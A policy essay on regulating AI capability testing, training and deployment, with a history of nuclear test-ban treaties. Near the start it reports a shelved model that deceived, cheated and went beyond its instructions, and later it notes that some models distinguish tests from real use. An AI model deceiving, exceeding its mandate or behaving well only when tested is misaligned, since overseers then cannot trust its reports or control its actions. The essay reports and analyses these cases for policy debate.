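Requiring tests is worthwhile only if the results affect what companies do. The clearest recent case where they did is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for further directions.

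The model OpenAI gave up was supposed to be a major improvement at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. That strength makes the fault more serious, because a model that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions before anyone notices.

However, these findings came from alignment evaluations, which test what a model is inclined to do. A restriction limited to tests of hacking or weapons skills might have allowed every test that led to the decision. The case is good evidence for testing models before release, but weaker evidence on whether dangerous-capability evaluations in particular are worth their risks.

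The original GPT-6 Astra is a better example of a capability test changing how a company handles a model internally. In August, when OpenAI's evaluations could not rule out critical hacking ability, the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also tightened the isolation of its internal systems, encrypted saved copies of the model and began monitoring complete records of the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI took these steps weeks before a rule tied to release would have required any.

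In both cases OpenAI acted voluntarily and decided for itself what counted as a failure. It may also have had commercial reasons not to sell an assistant that deceives its users. The two well-publicised decisions show that tests can influence what a company does, but not how often, because outsiders cannot count the times a company saw a worrying result and carried on. A legal requirement would make the most difference at companies that would otherwise test little, and those companies publish the least about their decisions.

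### Why a reassuring result proves less than an alarming one

A single working attack proves that a model can produce one, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model fails at a task in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have roughly a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Better elicitation would raise the attacker's odds further.

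OpenAI's finding in August that it "cannot rule out" critical ability reflects this difficulty. The company could keep looking for the ability or act as though it was there, and it did both.

More testing would still leave some doubt. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model may later gain access to tools that did not exist when evaluators tested it, and that evaluators may never think of the way it eventually causes harm. Small models are an imperfect guide to large ones, because some abilities appear only in larger models. Some models also show signs of distinguishing tests from ordinary use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

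A legal requirement could make the tests less informative. If a model must pass a known test before release, a developer has a reason to train it on similar questions, and the score may improve without the model becoming any safer. Shevlane and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker designed vehicles to pass emissions tests that they would have failed on the road. They recommend keeping some tests private. Tests can also become less informative by accident, when their questions end up on the internet and then in a model's training data.

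Publishing test results before a model's release could also lead rivals to cut their safety work. Scores on dangerous tasks often reflect a model's general ability, so a rival might see from them that it is falling behind and try to catch up. One remedy in the 2023 paper is for developers to tell each other only when a model passes a high danger threshold, and to hold back the details until deployment.

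The paper also warns of overtrust, in which people release a risky model because it passed its tests. A law could reduce this danger by imposing specific duties when tests find a dangerous ability, without entitling the developer to assume that the model is safe when they find none. These limits weaken the case for using tests to certify that a model is safe more than the case for using them to warn of danger, and a ban would take away those warnings.

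### When the law made testing a crime

Britain has already had something close to a ban on one kind of AI test, as a side effect of other laws. Making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is a crime, even if AI generated them, so a developer who tested whether a model would produce such images risked committing a crime if it did. Hanson (2025), writing as a Home Office minister in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, said that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tested for this. As a result, they could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that a fix had worked. He described the same problem for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without the subject's consent.

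The law held back people trying to make models safer, but it did not deter offenders in the same way. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse imagery online, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The percentage increase in the factsheet implies that the charity had found only 13 the year before. These figures do not show that the obstacle to testing caused the rise. Offenders often train an existing model further on abuse imagery, and a developer's test of the original might not have prevented that.

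In November 2025 the government proposed to let approved testers do this work. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. They could check models before release, though some campaigners wanted the government to do more, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Later that month Hanson presented the change to the House of Lords in a group of amendments he called "vital", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

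The scheme is effectively a licensing system. According to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), ministers can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against specified offences. They can attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to cover the scheme's running costs. The regulations can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise individual testers without returning to Parliament. The Home Office wanted this flexibility to approve new testers promptly and update technical conditions as AI changed.

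The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the government's page on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act alone did not authorise anyone to test, because the defence depends on the regulations. In its factsheet of 11 May, the government still described the defence as a power to permit relevant organisations to possess image generators for purposes such as testing. The Act also made it an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, to possess or supply a model adapted to produce abuse images. Testers will need the defence to study those models too.

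Parliament kept the prohibition and allowed approved exceptions rather than requiring developers to test, which suggests that a legislature can restrict a dangerous test without losing all the information it provides. The approach suits abuse imagery because the images are illegal for almost anyone to possess and few organisations need to produce them. A similar ban on hacking tests would need far more authorisations, because many security staff run such tests for defence, and a slow licensing office would delay their work.

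Speed would matter even for a narrow scheme. More than five months passed between the British announcement and the Act, and the regulations had to come after that. OpenAI released three models in September 2026 alone. If a restriction took effect before its exceptions were ready, several generations of models could go unexamined.

### Terms of use and safe harbours

Companies can discourage outside testing even when no law restricts it. Their terms of use often forbid red-teamers from trying to get round a model's safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that these terms, and the way companies enforce them, make independent researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues did not consider these an adequate substitute,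 partly because the programmes are not independent of the company.

The paper proposed that developers offer researchers two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action over safety research done in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for that work. Researchers need the second promise as well as the first because they can't finish a study if their account is suspended partway through, even if the company doesn't sue.

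In *Emerging Technology*, the Federation of American Scientists makes the case to Congress for a safe harbour. It argues that because tens of millions of Americans use these systems, their risks need continuing assessment after release as well as before it. It also warns against accepting companies' assurances that malicious users cannot get their systems to write malware or help with spying. Outside researchers can check those assurances only if they are free to test whether the systems can be misused in these ways.

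A safe harbour has to exclude someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards and sells it to criminals, even if they call it research. Legislators or companies would have to define good faith, for instance by requiring researchers to report a flaw privately and give the developer time to fix it before publishing. They would also have to decide how much damage a careless but honest researcher could do before losing protection.

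These disputes show that uncertainty alone can deter people from testing. A vague legal restriction would probably also discourage cautious researchers from running tests it was never meant to stop. Terms of use also restrict outsiders more than developers, who can run any test they like on their own models. If a government licensed only developers to test, the public would have to rely on information from the companies that profit from a release. The US government already runs the nuclear evaluations, but independent testers of hacking or biology would need their own way to get permission, with published conditions and decisions made before the model is released.

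## The case for regulating training or deployment

Rules that restrict tests and rules that require them both have governments intervene at the testing stage. Some people would limit training instead, so that the most dangerous models never exist and nobody has to test them. Others would regulate release and use, because the damage a model does depends on who has it, what they want and how well their targets can defend themselves.

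### A ceiling on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI smarter than humans, has drafted a treaty that would limit training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

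The draft limits training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), a rough measure of a run's size. It bans any run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors on site would then each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need no permission.

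Another limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP covers further training of models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the weights of many were already public. Nobody could recall those weights, but a government could try to stop people from substantially improving the models.

The compute limits complement a rule on hardware that would let anyone keep computing power equal to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. At full speed, 16 of these chips take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so an illegal run on unmonitored chips would be very slow. The ceiling is also lower than the amount of compute developers were already using for training in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to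 train.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Developers can estimate the amount of computation in advance, so a limit on computation can apply before a dangerous model exists. This is the main advantage of a training limit over any rule about tests, because a test needs a model that is at least partly trained, and by then someone can steal it.

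Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil made a similar proposal earlier, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). Its main provision was a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. It also included emergency plans and talks to set up an agency that would enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues keep the cap in their draft and add detailed rules on chips and research, because they think a cap alone would soon stop working.

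The draft would let its technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities the body considers safe, even above the ceiling, though either the United States or China could veto an exemption. Most dangerous-capability evaluations would not need one, because the draft does not count running or prompting a finished model as training, and further training to elicit capabilities would need approval only above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Testers could therefore continue most of their current work, but they would have few new models to test.

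### When methods improve

A fixed ceiling becomes less strict as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a legal run at the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what once took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. After a little more than four years, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which needs no permission, would match an original run at the ceiling.

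Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. An approach to AI that needed few chips would fall outside the treaty's main limits.

The technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. Lower thresholds would also require monitoring smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues find neither clearly feasible nor morally acceptable. So the draft bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work can make the ban enforceable, since probably no more than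 tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

This is the weakest part of the plan. Virologists struggled to say in advance which experiments would make a pathogen more dangerous, and AI researchers would have similar trouble judging an idea that makes training cheaper for both medical software and chatbots. Watching the human researchers would also not be enough if AI agents could do the forbidden work. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

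The assumption that existing models are safe to use is also out of date. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more intrusive measures. Less than a year after they published the draft, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had met its critical threshold for hacking. Whether that counts as catastrophic is debatable, but a treaty negotiated now would need to cover the running of existing models, because a limit on new training would not restrict a model that has already reached the threshold.

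### Slowing down without a treaty

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but wants developers to go more slowly. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He proposes a law that would, among other things, block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Regulators couldn't apply these thresholds without tests, and Amodei would make tests by government agencies or licensed organisations compulsory.

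Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of two to three days, which he suspects is slightly too low. Anthropic stopped one pretraining run but not its research, so staff can keep looking for better methods, which will make the delayed run more productive when it starts. The estimate comes from a model with wide uncertainty, built by people who want a much stronger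 slowdown. It also doesn't measure progress toward Anthropic's stated goal, since six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. Still, it gives legislators reason to think that a limit on training runs may achieve little if experiments can continue.

Some commenters on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) doubted that Anthropic had given up anything by pausing. One asked whether it had finished pretraining a set of models and was moving on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Outsiders cannot settle this because they don't know how Anthropic would otherwise have used its chips.

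In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. For an example company that uses 64% of its computing power this way, they estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Unlike a limit on single training runs, the cap would also cover experiments that make training more efficient, so it would partly address the efficiency problem without forbidding any line of research. They say they are not very confident in the details. They also expect the year to be too short by itself and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

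Larsen and Dean treat evaluations as internal use of a model and count them against this cap if they help make models more capable. Work that serves both safety and capability counts in full. If a company fed the results of a hacking evaluation back into training, the evaluation would count against its restricted share, so the company might run fewer evaluations or keep the results from the training team.

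Waiting periods are another way to slow development. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later models. Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. If it kept to that throughout a period of rapid progress, Lifland expects delays of roughly two and four weeks respectively, considerably longer than those from the postponed pretraining. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is unimpressed by the offer, which he compares to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

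The usual objection to these measures is that China would catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI, and that this advantage matters more than a lead of a few months in research. More chips allow more experiments and, increasingly, more AI workers. The argument is stronger for a modest slowdown than for the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, who concede that it would give up America's technological lead. A low ceiling on training also makes extra chips less useful for building new models.

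### Regulating release and use

The argument for acting later is that the same ability can do good or harm. OpenAI reported the browser flaws that Astra had exploited, but a criminal with the same attack would have used it. The training run and the test result would be identical in both cases, so a rule about use can distinguish them but a rule about training or testing cannot. A rule about use could, for instance, limit the most advanced hacking functions to vetted customers or punish the break-in.

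In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, whatever governments do to stop their spread. They therefore want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call society's resilience the most neglected. In their view, both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics pay too much attention to the models and too little to the institutions that determine what the models change. They grant that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but argue that preserving the status quo should not be a goal in itself.

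Resilience against hacking could mean fixing flaws faster and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach, while resilience against a new pathogen could mean spotting outbreaks early and making vaccines quickly. Some of the risk comes from ordinary use, with no attacker. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect the infrastructure from the resulting risks. Even if a model passes every test for weapons capabilities, a power company can cause a blackout by handing control to it if it is unreliable.

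Legislators can also rely on liability, which makes companies pay for harm they could have avoided with reasonable care. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation and says neither is enough alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and thinks companies' incentives aren't aligned well enough for liability to be enough. A lawsuit comes after the damage, and a company that caused a large enough disaster could not pay for the harm.

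The most obvious weakness of resilience is that it may be too slow. Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders can keep up, since attack may be cheaper than defence for some technologies, possibly including biological weapons. They accept that people might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but expect a period before then in which AI can attack them. Kapoor and colleagues' call for resilience is compatible with this worry, because it doesn't imply that a government should wait for the defences to be ready before it limits anything.

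### Would states agree to limits?

James Lewis, who writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks a treaty is not achievable for now (*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, 2026). A treaty would require the main powers to see the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They would also have to agree that it needs a joint response, and he sees little sign of this in Beijing or Moscow. The talks would have to stay small, because every extra participant makes agreement harder. But Russia, Europe and perhaps India would want to take part.

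Lewis also suspects that China might negotiate mainly to hold the United States back. In talks on conventional weapons, he writes, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American arms but not its own. A ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cover Chinese models too, since China's DeepSeek-V3 exceeded it, but the side with more chips would still give up more.

Since Lewis wrote in August, the White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, as Amodei notes. A hotline would do far less than limits on training, but it suggests that the two governments see some shared danger. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist and propose to build up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. Lewis's objections apply only to agreements between states, not to a national law on training, though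 such a law would not bind foreign developers.

Lewis argues that AI makes sophisticated biological weapons easier to design but not easier to use. A pathogen is unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own side. He probably gives too much weight to how rarely anyone has used biological weapons, since the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. His argument also does not apply to hacking, where a failed attack does the attacker little harm.

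### Models that never reach the market

Rules on releasing models don't cover accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face breach, or much of what a company does with its own models. A company could use an unreleased model for months to design its successor. This may be the model's most consequential use, and no user outside the company would see it.

Theft is another gap, because the developer's terms, classifiers and vetting of customers no longer apply once someone steals a model's weights. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that a rival could instead steal a more efficient training method and use it to build a dangerous model that the original company never built. A rule that covers only the safety of deployments would not address this. Westover considers the companies' security poor and cites several embarrassing failures.

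One reply is to extend the rule to training and internal use. Amodei wants companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and would let the government block either. Lifland expects bitter disputes over the judgements involved but supports the proposal because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. A waiting period would also restrict what may be the most important internal use, without requiring anyone to decide whether a model is safe. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates such waits and caps on research computation about equally, slightly favours the caps, and concludes that using both seems best. A law that governs training and internal use this closely would largely abandon the idea of regulating only release.

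Supporters of resilience instead reply that a hospital with well-protected computers is safer whether the attacker bought access to a model, stole it or trained it in another country. Unlike any rule on training or release, this kind of defence doesn't depend on knowing which models exist. It helps less when a company loses control of its own model, because the earliest damage may happen inside the company.

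Westover also argues that if a company may not deploy a model that looks dangerous, it has a reason not to give the model tasks where it might behave badly, such as hacking evaluations. A strict release rule could then leave everyone less informed about what the newest models can do, much as a ban on tests would. A legislature that wanted the rule would probably also have to require the tests or let outsiders run them.

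### What each would still test

Supporters of training limits would still need to know whether the ceiling was in the right place. Scher and colleagues provide for evaluations of models in the monitored band, between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so that the technical body can see how far methods have improved and adjust the thresholds. If a model of a permitted size begins to perform tasks that once took a far larger one, the ceiling is too high. The body would also need evidence before granting an exemption or letting a halted run continue. A government that could hold back development but not measure risk would not know when to act. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats these two abilities as separate requirements for safety.

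Not all of these tests need to be realistic attacks. A fixed set of ordinary tasks might be enough to detect a change in efficiency, and testers could run it offline with the safeguards on. Deciding whether an existing model is too dangerous to keep running is harder and would require the kind of elicitation that Astra went through.

People who would regulate use need tests for other purposes. Companies need them to choose safeguards, as supporters of compulsory testing argue. To decide what to fix first, defenders such as hospitals and banks would want trials against guarded networks like their own. Kapoor and colleagues plan frequent evaluations on long, messy tasks, including AI research. In an early round, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. A ban on tests for dangerous hacking skills would still allow those evaluations, but it would deprive defenders of much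 of the information they need.

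## What limits on weapons tests achieved

Governments have limited nuclear tests in stages since 1963. The limits greatly reduced radioactive fallout and made new kinds of thermonuclear warhead very hard to develop. They did not stop states from building simple bombs or from keeping and modernising their existing arsenals. It is harder to tell how much of the restraint came from the treaties, because states often gave up tests they no longer needed.

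### Three treaties

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the tester's borders. According to Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, protests about the effects on health and the environment led to the treaty, and the nuclear powers then continued to develop new weapons by testing underground. The United States carried out most of its tests after signing. France and China never joined and continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

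The 1963 treaty therefore protected people downwind of tests far more than it restrained weapons. It did have some military effect, however. In *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) point out that it limited what the armed forces could learn about the electromagnetic pulse from explosions in near space and the craters made by large surface explosions.

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground tests of weapons with a yield, or energy release, of more than 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The largest earlier tests far exceeded this limit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) gives 15,000 kilotons for the biggest American explosion, in 1954, and about 50,000 for the biggest Soviet one, in 1961.

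The two governments gave up less by accepting the limit than these figures suggest. Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, recalls that by the early 1970s both sides had largely finished developing their highest-yield warheads and had much less need for very large tests. They also wanted an agreement to support the temporary improvement in their relations. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, Timerbaev (2007) repeats an account he heard from a former deputy to Henry Kissinger of how they chose the number. The American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger thought this too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, and President Nixon then proposed 150 at the Moscow summit. If the account is right, the figure came from bargaining and had little to do with which weapons it would prevent.

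The limit also took effect late. A Department of State telegram to American diplomats gave the start date as 31 March 1976, almost two years after the signing, and the United States conducted several more large tests in the interval. Neither side ratified the treaty for many years, and it came into force only in December 1990, but both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit, according to the FAS page on the treaty. A White House statement in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* said that the treaty removed the possibility of testing weapons beyond "the fractional-megaton range". Both sides could still build weapons too powerful to test. The American W88 submarine warhead, which entered service more than a decade later, has a reported yield of about 475 kilotons. Designers could test its components and reduced-yield versions without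 exceeding the limit.

A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to explosions for civilian purposes such as digging canals and storing gas. The Soviet Union carried out 124 such explosions between 1965 and 1988. Timerbaev explains that nobody can distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosion from a military one, so a state could have passed off weapons tests as engineering.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 ended both exceptions by banning all nuclear explosions, of any size and for any purpose. The treaty contains no technical definition of an explosion, but the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small.

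### Why the comprehensive ban is not in force

The CTBT takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it by September 2026. Nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

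President Clinton signed the treaty, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed two thirds. Republican opponents argued that it would make the arsenal harder to modernise and that other states would cheat undetected. No president has asked the Senate to vote again. Vladimir Putin presented Russia's withdrawal as matching the American position. Russian authorities still blame the United States for the deadlock, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

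The treaty still has some force. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, notes that states which have signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect. In 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council said that any nuclear test explosion would defeat the test ban treaty's purpose. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century.

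In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis", because other countries had testing programmes. The order was confusing, since the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and constantly tests them without explosions. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) recounts that some people expected explosions and others thought Trump meant missile tests, and that statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant. The energy secretary denied any plan for nuclear explosions.

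None had followed by December 2026, and the treaty was still not in force. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests that year, but he believes the White House is still exploring its options. The United States accuses China and Russia of very small secret tests, but the Arms Control Association noted in October that nobody had independently confirmed them. That month the administration was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026).

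### Weapons that need no test, and weapons that do

The Hiroshima bomb had never undergone a nuclear test. It was a gun-type weapon, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another so that the two sustain a chain reaction. Its designers did not test it because they trusted the principle and had little uranium to spare. They were much less sure of the other wartime design, which uses chemical explosives to squeeze plutonium evenly from all sides, so they tested it in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima.

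South Africa later built six gun-type devices and, as far as is known, never exploded one. It gave them up in 1989, as an article in the magazine Asterisk recounts. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an assessment for the US government, concludes that a state with modest industry and no experience of testing could confidently build a simple fission bomb if it had enough uranium or plutonium. A test ban would not prevent this, and the main obstacle is getting the material.

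A modern strategic warhead is much harder to trust without a test because it has two stages, and the second can work only if the first does. Von Hippel and colleagues describe the sequence from public sources. Chemical explosives compress the core of the first stage, the primary, and start a fission explosion. Most designs then "boost" the explosion with a little hydrogen gas, which fuses and releases neutrons that cause more fission. The gas fuses only at around 100 million degrees, and von Hippel and colleagues estimate that a practical weapon needs a yield of about one kiloton to get that hot. X-rays from the primary must then compress and ignite the second stage, which takes a primary of about ten kilotons.

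The weapon also has to be light enough for a missile. The Hiroshima bomb weighed more than four tonnes, while a primary of the kind von Hippel and colleagues describe weighs about 100 kilograms and releases roughly two thirds as much energy. Designers save weight by removing material that would otherwise provide a margin for error. In the 1980s they needed about ten tests to certify even a modest improvement to an existing type of warhead. Von Hippel and colleagues therefore thought a ban on tests above one kiloton would prevent new types of weapon with yields over a few kilotons.

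The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion 25 years later. It judged that a newcomer could have no confidence in a two-stage weapon without tests of several kilotons, which outsiders would probably detect. Even Russia and China would probably need several such tests before deploying a strategic weapon outside the range of designs they had already tested.

India's case shows how a pause in testing can leave a design in doubt. In 1998 Indian officials announced a successful thermonuclear test of about 45 kilotons. Many foreign seismologists estimated a considerably lower yield, and in 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the tests, said that the device had fallen well short. The government and several of its leading scientists rejected this. India has not tested since, so the dispute remains unresolved, and military planners may have to allow for the possibility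 that the critics are right.

North Korea, which has never signed the CTBT, kept testing despite UN sanctions. It claimed a hydrogen bomb in January 2016, but the explosion was too small to persuade most outside experts. Most estimates put the yield of its sixth and most recent test, in September 2017, above 100 kilotons. That made the claim much more credible, although outsiders cannot confirm the bomb's design from the size of the explosion. By continuing to test, North Korea gained evidence of a kind that India does not have.

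American weapons scientists expected a test ban to restrict them. In 1985 C. Paul Robinson of the Los Alamos laboratory told Congress that a ban would stop them from validating weapons for new purposes, such as warheads that burrow towards buried bunkers. He also wanted to learn more about using the microwaves from a nuclear explosion to disable mobile missiles. Others hoped for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The United States has deployed neither the microwave weapon nor the laser. The end of testing in 1992 only partly explains this, because the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason to build them and the laser had serious technical problems.

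### How tested states kept their arsenals

Opponents of a comprehensive ban in the 1980s argued that old warheads would become unreliable without tests. An official at the Livermore weapons laboratory wrote that more than a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had run into reliability problems, and that nuclear tests had helped to discover or correct three quarters of these. But the United States carried out about 20 tests a year between 1970 and 1985, and only eight in the whole period had the stated purpose of correcting defects in stockpiled weapons. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate that perhaps another eight were done to find out how serious a problem was. Staff found most faults by taking warheads apart and inspecting them.

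After 1992 the United States expanded this work into a programme called stockpile stewardship, all of which the CTBT permits. Staff dismantle sample warheads every year and look for corrosion, cracks and other signs of ageing. They set off the chemical explosives around mock-ups that contain no material capable of a chain reaction, and X-ray the metal as it collapses. In subcritical experiments they use real plutonium, but too little, or too weakly compressed, to sustain a chain reaction. Scientists feed the measurements into computer models of the whole explosion and check the models against records from more than 1,000 past American tests. If a part has aged badly, they can refurbish or replace it while staying close to a design that worked.

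The National Research Council found in 2012 that the programme had worked better than experts expected ten years earlier. It judged that the United States could keep its stockpile safe and reliable for the foreseeable future without test explosions, if it kept paying for the laboratories and skilled staff. Spring (2012) disagreed, warning in *CTBT*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that technical experts were still divided over the risks.

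Other nuclear powers took similar measures. France could not guarantee that it could make exact copies of its existing warheads, so it used its final series of tests in 1995 to validate a "robust warhead" designed with later replacement in mind. Russia and China modernised their forces during the moratorium, mostly with new missiles and submarines, which a test ban does not restrict. The National Research Council found more generally that, under a ban, states can deploy with confidence only designs within the range of those they have already tested.

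The same ban therefore affects each state differently. Arundhati Ghose, India's negotiator in 1996, objected that the CTBT left the established powers free to refine their weapons in laboratories. India also refused to sign unless those powers committed to a timetable for disarmament. In 1987, by contrast, the American government had argued that it needed tests more than the Soviet Union did, because American warheads were highly optimised while the Soviet Union's bigger missiles could carry heavier and simpler designs.

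India had the better case on this point. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's nuclear tests. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) interviewed experts who warned that if the country resumed testing, others would follow and get a chance to catch up. The moratorium protects an American advantage in knowledge, which helps explain why the United States has kept to it without ratifying the treaty.

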